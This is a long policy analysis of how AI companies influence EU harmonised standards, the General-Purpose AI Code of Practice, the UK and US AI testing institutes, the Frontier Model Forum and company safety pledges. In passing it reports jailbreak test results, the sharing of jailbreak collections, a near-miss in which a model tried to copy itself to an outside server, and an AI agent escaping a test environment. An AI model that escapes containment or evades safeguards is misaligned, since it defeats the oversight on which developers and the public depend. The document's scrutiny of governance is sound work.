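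Several key people involved in the work opposed the decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). ETUC reported that the committee's chair drew up a plan to address the experts' concerns. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

The new procedure could increase or reduce companies' influence. A small group makes it harder for one employer to dominate through numbers. But the experts who are "already active" probably include many whose employers pay for their time, and the announcement did not name the members. Civil society groups stand to lose more. They have no vote, so most of their influence comes from arguing in the working groups and commenting on drafts. The new procedure leaves less time for discussion and can postpone answers to their comments until after publication.

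EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to be published. CEN and CENELEC announced it on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, writing, "This standard changes everything." Nine days earlier, BSI had noted that the Official Journal did not yet cite the standard. Until it does, following the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity.

### The Ombudsman's decision

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

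Part of the dispute concerned what counts as law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argued that this applies only once a standard is cited in the Official Journal. In its view, drafts and minutes are not law, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, published with *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to require more openness.

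The Commission's legal point is sound within its limits, but it makes it hard to scrutinize a standard at a useful time. Before a standard is cited, the public cannot see how the experts reached a compromise. Once companies start to rely on the cited standard, changing it becomes more disruptive. Parliament and national governments can formally object to a cited standard, but without the drafting record they would have to find its weaknesses from the final text alone.

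Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions.

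The decision clears the Commission of failing in its duties. It does not settle whether companies weakened a standard, because the inquiry examined the Commission's oversight rather than who made which changes to the text. Some of the improvement may also be due to the pressure. The committee launched its questionnaire two months after the Observatory published its figures in January 2025.

### Who may vote, and what a new law could change

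The EU has already tried once to limit companies' power over harmonised standards. Under Regulation 2022/2480, which amended the 2012 law on standardisation, only representatives of the national standards institutes may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, whether to start new work under it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. The regulation was aimed mainly at ETSI, where companies are members in their own right and can vote directly.

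This rule made little difference to CEN and CENELEC, where national institutes already held the votes. It also protects only the decisions at the beginning and end of the process. A multinational can still join several institutes, help write the draft and argue for it in each mirror committee before the vote.

The Commission planned to propose a new standardisation law at the end of September 2026 as part of a package called the European Product Act, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. KAN is a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting. In *European Product Act*, CEN and CENELEC supported revising the rules for standards, product safety and market surveillance together. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and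 civil society groups, asked for more funding for under-represented groups, easier access to standards and clearer governance of technical committees.

The new law could also require every expert to name their employer and any client who pays for their work on a standard. CEN and CENELEC could then cap the number of people from one company in a working group, much as the IETF does for the committee that selects its leaders. Without a public list of employers, outsiders could not check whether the cap was working.

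## Whether company access weakened the European code for general-purpose AI

The JTC 21 standards cover high-risk systems such as hiring software. The EU needed guidance sooner for general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and used a different process to write it. Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand people could comment, and no company had a vote. But the companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters.

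### Who wrote the code and who could talk to them

The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required them to have "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, and to declare any interests related to the code. The office said it might publish the declarations. As with the AI Act's Scientific Panel, the Commission had to decide for itself whether a research grant or a past job at a developer ruled someone out. The chairs were unpaid, which must have favoured people whose university or institute would keep paying them.

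The AI Office looked for people without conflicts of interest instead of requiring them to leave their jobs, which is closer to IARC's approach than to FASB's. An August 2024 opinion piece in Euronews argued that the chairs' independence would be crucial because companies would attend extra workshops.

| Group | Working groups and written comments | Separate workshops with the chairs |
|---|---|---|
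| Model providers with existing or planned EU operations | Yes | In every drafting round |
| Other companies and trade associations | Yes | No |
| Civil society groups present in the EU | Yes | One, after the third draft |
| Academics and independent experts | Yes, as individuals | No |

The AI Office justified its workshops with providers by calling them the "main addressees" of the code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the providers' responses among its sources. Companies could therefore discuss the code with the drafters before anyone else had a draft to criticise, although everyone could answer a written consultation.

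Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that the other participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted on each other's, and that the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. The office had promised to keep everyone informed about the provider workshops, for instance by circulating minutes, but the investigators' sources said no minutes arrived.

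The rules for chairs also did not cover the consultants who supported the process. Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But someone who summarises hundreds of submissions can influence a text without drafting any of it. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

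### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

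By 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board had confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can point to the code when the AI Office asks how they meet the Act, while other providers must show compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (Mishcon de Reya, 2025) notes that following the code gives no presumption of conformity, so the code still has less legal force than a cited harmonised standard.

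The Commission could also make the code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, or write common rules itself if the code proved inadequate. Companies therefore could not escape their obligations by refusing to sign. But they had some leverage even without a vote, because the Commission wanted signatures and would have been embarrassed if none of the main developers had signed.

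### Four safety provisions from first draft to final text

The November 2024 draft was deliberately general, and its drafters expected to add, remove and change measures. This section compares it with the text published on 10 July 2025, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes measure by measure.

| Provision | First draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
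| Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, plus a process for finding others | Laxer on discrimination |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required, with two exceptions | More specific |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses, without undue delay | Serious incidents, with first reports due in 2 to 15 days | Narrower but easier to check |
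| Publication | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Laxer |

The change on discrimination has the clearest link to company lobbying. The second draft, published in December 2024, required companies to address systemic risks, which still included large-scale illegal discrimination, and listed additional risks they could consider. Google and Microsoft then sent EU governments confidential papers asking, in identical wording, to make addressing discrimination optional. The third draft made that change in March 2025.

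This is fairly good evidence that the companies influenced the text, but the papers went to governments, not to the provider workshops, so companies without special access to the chairs could have sent them too. The drafters may also have changed the list for their own reasons. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) reports one explanation, which was that rights risks arise more clearly in finished systems, so the companies that build those systems should address them. The letter replied that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties others have. Both points have some merit. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it, but an employer usually cannot retrain a biased model.

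The final text partly reversed the change. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final text is stricter on discrimination than the third draft, which required companies to consider it only in some circumstances, but weaker than the first. Civil society groups and eight current and former members of the European Parliament had objected to the third draft, so public criticism probably also had some effect.

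The first draft also listed the use of models to automate AI research as a separate risk. The final text lists it among the capabilities that can contribute to other risks. There is no public evidence that a company asked for this change.

The final code requires external evaluation before release, even though the industry had resisted it, according to a source at a non-profit who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. A company may skip the evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. A model that scores clearly higher on the relevant benchmarks does not qualify, so the exception covers minor updates more easily than a new flagship model. A company may also release a model without external evaluation if it has searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none.

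The second exception could become a loophole, since the company runs the search. But it also addresses a question the chairs raised in their first draft about how to allow for the "current immaturity" of the evaluation industry. The rule is hard to apply until someone decides who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office was still asking experts about this almost a year after publication, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

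The final text replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents. A company must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to someone's health. Deadlines are easier to enforce, but companies no longer have to report every near-miss, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself to an outside server. They must now provide data on near-misses only when it helps to explain a serious incident. Safety regulators in other fields value near-miss reports because they arrive before anyone is hurt. It is not publicly known who asked for the requirement to be removed.

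The publication rule weakened most. Under the first draft, companies would have published their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage risk, and their reports on individual models, though they could have removed dangerous or commercially sensitive passages. Under the final text they publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so the change mainly affects outsiders who want to check the companies' work.

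The chairs had asked in the first draft whether publication might increase some risks. A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them, but redaction would have dealt with that problem, so this risk does not explain why publication became conditional. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes extracts from lobby papers, but these concern discrimination and copyright and do not show who wanted this change.

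### Complaints from both sides

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". That was true by number of participants, but the claim leaves out the workshops. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It also complained that "members of civil society" led the working groups, although the chairs included several professors.

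In April 2025 the US government's Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews reported. As in FASB's dispute over stock options, independent drafters could not stop the industry's supporters from applying political pressure outside the drafting process.

Civil society participants complained about having too little time, as well as about the workshops. They sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft arrived almost a month late and without notice, and groups with only one or two people working on the code had to respond quickly. Reporters Without Borders withdrew, while others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

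The chairs presented their work as a synthesis of all the submissions. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 427 responses to the initial consultation, 354 to the first draft and 336 to the second, and stresses that the drafters had no financial interests. These figures don't show whose comments the drafters adopted. The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before the investigation appeared. When the final code came out, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, praised it in terms close to the critics' complaint. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to the privacy association IAPP.

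The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), notes that the code had to clarify a law from the previous Commission's term after EU policy had shifted towards competitiveness and simpler rules. In February 2025 Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Drafters who wanted the Commission's approval therefore had reason to soften the text even if no company had asked them to.

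Influence is hardest to trace after March 2025, when participants had sent their final comments and the chairs were finishing the text in private. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) said in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was then giving privileged access to a few leading US companies. Yet the text became stricter on discrimination during those months.

### Whether taking part led companies to sign

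Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including Anthropic, and records that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

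If having a say makes companies more willing to comply, those at the provider workshops should have signed the code. Of the eleven organisations that Corporate Europe Observatory names as invited or involved, six signed (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral) and five did not (Meta, Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and Silo AI). Some of those five may have had little to gain from signing, since a company that sells no large model in the EU hardly needs the code.

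Concessions to industry did not guarantee that companies would sign the code. Meta had said it would not sign without significant changes. The third draft met several of the industry's demands, but Meta still refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The concessions may have persuaded other companies, but those companies also had a legal reason to sign, because the Act would bind them either way and the code offered an easier way to show compliance. Nobody can tell how much each motive mattered without knowing which companies would have signed the stricter first draft.

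xAI's choice suggests that safety was not the main obstacle. The company accepted the chapter on the most dangerous models but called the copyright rules an overreach, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The non-profit source made a similar point about the drafting, saying the resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In the third draft, a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. So company pressure may have weakened the copyright chapter more than the safety chapter.

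### What the safety chapter added to existing practice

By early 2025, most leading developers had already published safety frameworks. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found a relevant passage from at least five companies. Much of the draft was therefore familiar to the industry, although a relevant passage does not prove that a company fully followed the measure.

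This is partly by design, since the chairs started from existing best practice and from commitments companies had made at international summits. The final chapter adds most where it turns voluntary practices into duties. A developer that used to hire outside testers when it suited the release schedule now needs a reason not to hire them. It has to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and meet deadlines for incident reports. It also has to assess harmful manipulation, which some company frameworks left out.

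The code requires companies to publish less than several of them already did. A company that had published its full framework could replace it with a summary and still comply. The chapter is therefore stricter than existing practice mostly in what companies must do for the regulator.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The code had little enforcement behind it in its first year, because the Act's rules for new models applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. By late November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, the questions about breached containment that the Scientific Panel had helped to write.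 The requests show that signing the code does not protect a company from scrutiny, but they do not show whether either company had broken it.

In October the Commission was still working on the procedure for investigations and fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by delaying an investigation.

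The AI Office also has to settle what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study the AI Office commissioned, concluded that the measure assigning responsibility for risk within a company needed the most clarification in its part of the code. Signatories can discuss such matters regularly in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to keep the code's application consistent. A regulator needs to talk to the companies it supervises, but a lenient reading of "qualified" or "independent" could weaken the testing rule without changing its wording. Critics who focused on company access during the drafting may need to watch this taskforce just as closely.

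### The missing energy data

The clearest alleged gap between the Act and the code concerns energy. The Act requires providers to document how much energy a model uses. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that providers who don't know the figure can base it on the computing resources used. But according to the Green Software Foundation, the code lets providers leave out the figure if they lack "critical information" from the company that supplied their computing power or hardware.

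A provider can often roughly estimate the energy used in training without a meter reading. Suppose training took 10²⁵ operations on chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew one kilowatt, including cooling. It would have used about 7 million kilowatt-hours. If the chips were half as efficient, the figure would be 14 million. A provider that rents its chips may not know which figure is closer, but it could report the range.

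Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called the exemption a loophole in July 2025 and asked the Commission to fix it. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman that October (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*), and the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

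There is no public evidence that companies obtained the exemption through the workshops, and a provider may really lack the data. The Commission's position is a problem regardless of who asked for the exemption. If a regulator can only accept or reject a whole code, it will probably accept one with a single provision weaker than the law, because rejecting the code would mean losing all the other provisions. Signatories can then follow a code that requires less than the Act.

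Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on energy data in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Commission had commissioned a study on how to measure AI's energy use and consulted on it that spring, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A common method would make it harder for a provider to argue that it cannot produce a figure for energy use.

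## Whether bodies that depend on AI companies can set strict standards

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a provider that refuses. The government institutes in London and Washington that test the same models have neither power, so although no company has a seat on them, they need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. AI companies have also founded their own bodies, which know more about the models but are less independent of developers.

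### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI and said it would not be a regulator. It can advise ministers, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, which comes from taxpayers.

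Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no regulatory powers. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also describes it in that role. The administration told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore tests companies' products and defends the same companies abroad, much as Codex has to protect consumers and ease trade.

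Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The UK institute has access agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *AI Security Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

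The UK government wants more from these companies than access. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports that, on the day it renamed the institute, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and scientific research and said it would seek similar deals with other leading companies to promote growth. A minister who hopes for investment from a company may not welcome a harsh assessment of its latest model, even if the testers are impartial.

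### Staff who come from the companies

The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. The UK government publishes his outside interests, including a partnership in the venture capital firm Plural, and says he agreed measures with the department's most senior official to manage potential conflicts. When he took his first government AI post in 2023, the measures included selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

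The US and UK treat ordinary staff differently. A US criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. A researcher who left Anthropic with $200,000 of its shares and joined the US institute would therefore have to sell most of the shares, obtain a waiver or stay away from Anthropic's models. An exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in the companies involved, but only if the shares are publicly traded. In the UK, civil servants must declare shareholdings that their position could help them benefit from, and must sell if told to. British managers therefore have more discretion, and outsiders can be less sure what those managers required.

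Divestment has become easier for former employees of one company, Anthropic. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), so they will have a market in which to sell.

Officials' future jobs are harder to deal with. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company while in office. The UK can make senior officials wait up to two years before taking some outside jobs. Applying that rule strictly to AI researchers would probably make recruitment much harder, because two years is a long time to be away from the field.

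### The American consortium

The US institute also gathers advice through a consortium, which the Commerce Department launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined, as did universities and civil society groups. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behavior from a model.

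The companies can give input, but NIST decides what goes into its guidance. In its main document on dangerous capabilities, a draft on managing the misuse of foundation models, NIST advises developers to estimate risks before building a model and to delay its release until they have reduced those risks enough. NIST published the first draft of this voluntary guidance in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

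The largest known change to the consortium's agenda came from the government. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that a new version of the members' agreement had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". Keeping companies out of the final decision did not protect the work from a change of administration, either here or at the US audit regulator.

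### What the institutes publish about the companies

An institute that needs a company's permission today will need it again for the next model. If this dependence softened the institutes' findings, they would probably criticise companies less, or less openly, when they needed the companies' cooperation. Five published results allow a rough comparison.

| Test | How the institute got the model | Finding | Developer named? |
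|---|---|---|---|
| UK, May 2024: five chatbots | Already in public use | Basic tricks defeated the safeguards of all five | No |
| UK and US, November 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release, by agreement | In most of the American tests, publicly known tricks defeated its safeguards | Yes |
| US, September 2025: ChatGPT Agent | By agreement | Two flaws that together could let an attacker take over a user's session | Yes, by OpenAI |
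| US, September 2025: DeepSeek | Free download | One model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common attack, against 8% for American models | Yes |
| UK, December 2025: leading models | Various | Testers found a way past the safeguards of every system | No |

The institutes have published findings that were unwelcome to companies. The Claude result is the clearest case, because it identified a developer that had cooperated. But the UK institute withheld the names in its two broadest surveys, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer product. By contrast, the Dutch institute that tested cigarettes named the brands. OpenAI itself announced the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, after fixing them within one business day.

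The harshest comparison concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. CAISI needed nothing from DeepSeek, and the administration wanted to discourage people from using its models. Both facts could explain the harshness, but the models may also have been worse.

The institutes have failed to get access to models before release at least once. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the British institute any such access, months after several companies had agreed at a UK summit to allow testing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told *Politico* that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The institutes have since tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the early trouble may have been partly practical. Limited time and resources also constrain the tests, as the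 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet warned.

Companies also need the institutes' testers, who can use classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that no developer can safely reproduce. Testing lets a company tell customers and legislators that a government examined its model. These benefits give the institutes some leverage, but only over companies that value them.

A public log of each request for access, the company's answer and the number of days allowed would be an easy improvement. Readers could then treat a refusal as a bad sign, as a sceptical committee does when a manufacturer doesn't disclose its test results.

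### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies able to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale can be members. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires each member to support outside evaluations, acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, and show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release. Each member must also help fund the Forum for at least three years.

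These conditions would exclude a developer that did no safety work. But they apply to admission, and they don't include regular inspections like those that made the nuclear industry's safety institute effective.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund the organisation, representatives of the members oversee it, and it does not lobby. The companies do their own lobbying. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, at least four of whom work in policy or public affairs. When the Forum launched, its founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*). The Forum's current summary of its governance mentions only the executive director and the companies' board.

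The Forum's revenue rose from $2 million in its 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, less than a twentieth of the UK institute's budget. It has still published a good deal, including technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. Smaller developers and regulators can learn from these reports how the leading companies work. But the reports mostly describe what members already do or agree on, so they do little to make standards stricter.

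One of its papers proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would publish some results, share others with trusted experts and keep the rest private. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed result could help an attacker. But developers also have commercial reasons to hide bad results, which makes them poor judges of which results to disclose at each level.

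The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million project that its founding companies and several philanthropies paid for. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test, now available to regulators and academics, of whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, first managed the fund. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an organisation that AI companies govern now manages money for testing AI companies' products.

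Confidential cooperation may be the Forum's most useful work. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Companies have good reason to do this, because an attack that works on one model often works on others. They have less reason to set each other expensive requirements, and the Forum has no power to impose any.

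### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Adding campaign groups to an industry body does not by itself give it such power. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016, and soon gave non-profit organisations as many board seats as companies had. The digital rights group Access Now joined because it hoped to help establish policies and "accountability mechanisms", but it warned that ethical principles needed to be backed by binding rules (Access Now's *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*).

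Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. Its letter said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Partnership's members disagreed too widely for its publications to take that position, and VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reports that Access Now did not expect this to change.

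The second complaint is weak evidence of capture, since a body with many kinds of members will rarely adopt one member's strongest demand. The first complaint is more serious, though it is one group's judgement after a short membership. Access Now called the discussions a good learning experience, which is close to what MSI Integrity concluded about multi-stakeholder bodies in general.

### Company safety frameworks under competition

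AI developers wrote their own safety rules in the absence of binding ones. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the protections a model required to its capabilities. For example, if tests showed that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger security and safeguards before releasing it, and would have to pause if it could not provide them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within months.

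The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build such weapons. But *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published at the time of the release, pointed out that the company had removed its original promise to define its next safety level before reaching this one.

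On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised detailed risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

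There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's change to its safety policy. The old policy implied that a sufficiently capable model would need protection against theft by governments, which no developer could provide quickly without stopping most other work. If Anthropic alone had stopped, less careful companies might have taken the lead. The company said its new version of the policy separated advice for the whole industry from "what we can achieve as an individual company", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

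Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic shifting into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. The logic of the pledge is also weak, because a promise to pause does little to constrain a company if it lapses when rivals are pressing ahead. That is when the promise matters most, since pausing is easy when nobody is close behind.

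Anthropic's rivals had already allowed for this. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind also says in its framework that its measures have less value unless the rest of the industry adopts them. Both companies are being honest about competition, but one careless company could lead several others to relax their requirements.

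Companies have nevertheless slowed down without a rule requiring it. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

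Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect a short delay to be ruinous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so the delay may also have helped its reputation. Still, both companies paused by choice and could have ended their pauses at any time.

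### Whether companies kept their promises

The White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the companies on public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

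A zero here means the researchers found no public sign of compliance. A company may protect its weights well and sensibly not disclose how. The scores for matters such as publishing safety reports are more reliable, because the companies committed to the disclosure itself.

Transparency has not steadily improved, either. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from new questions and newly covered companies, such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so competition does not force every company to be equally secretive.

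In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR later counted 12 developers with such a policy, including some that had signed after the summit. Companies adopted this commitment fairly widely, probably because each could decide what its own framework required.

### From company practice to law

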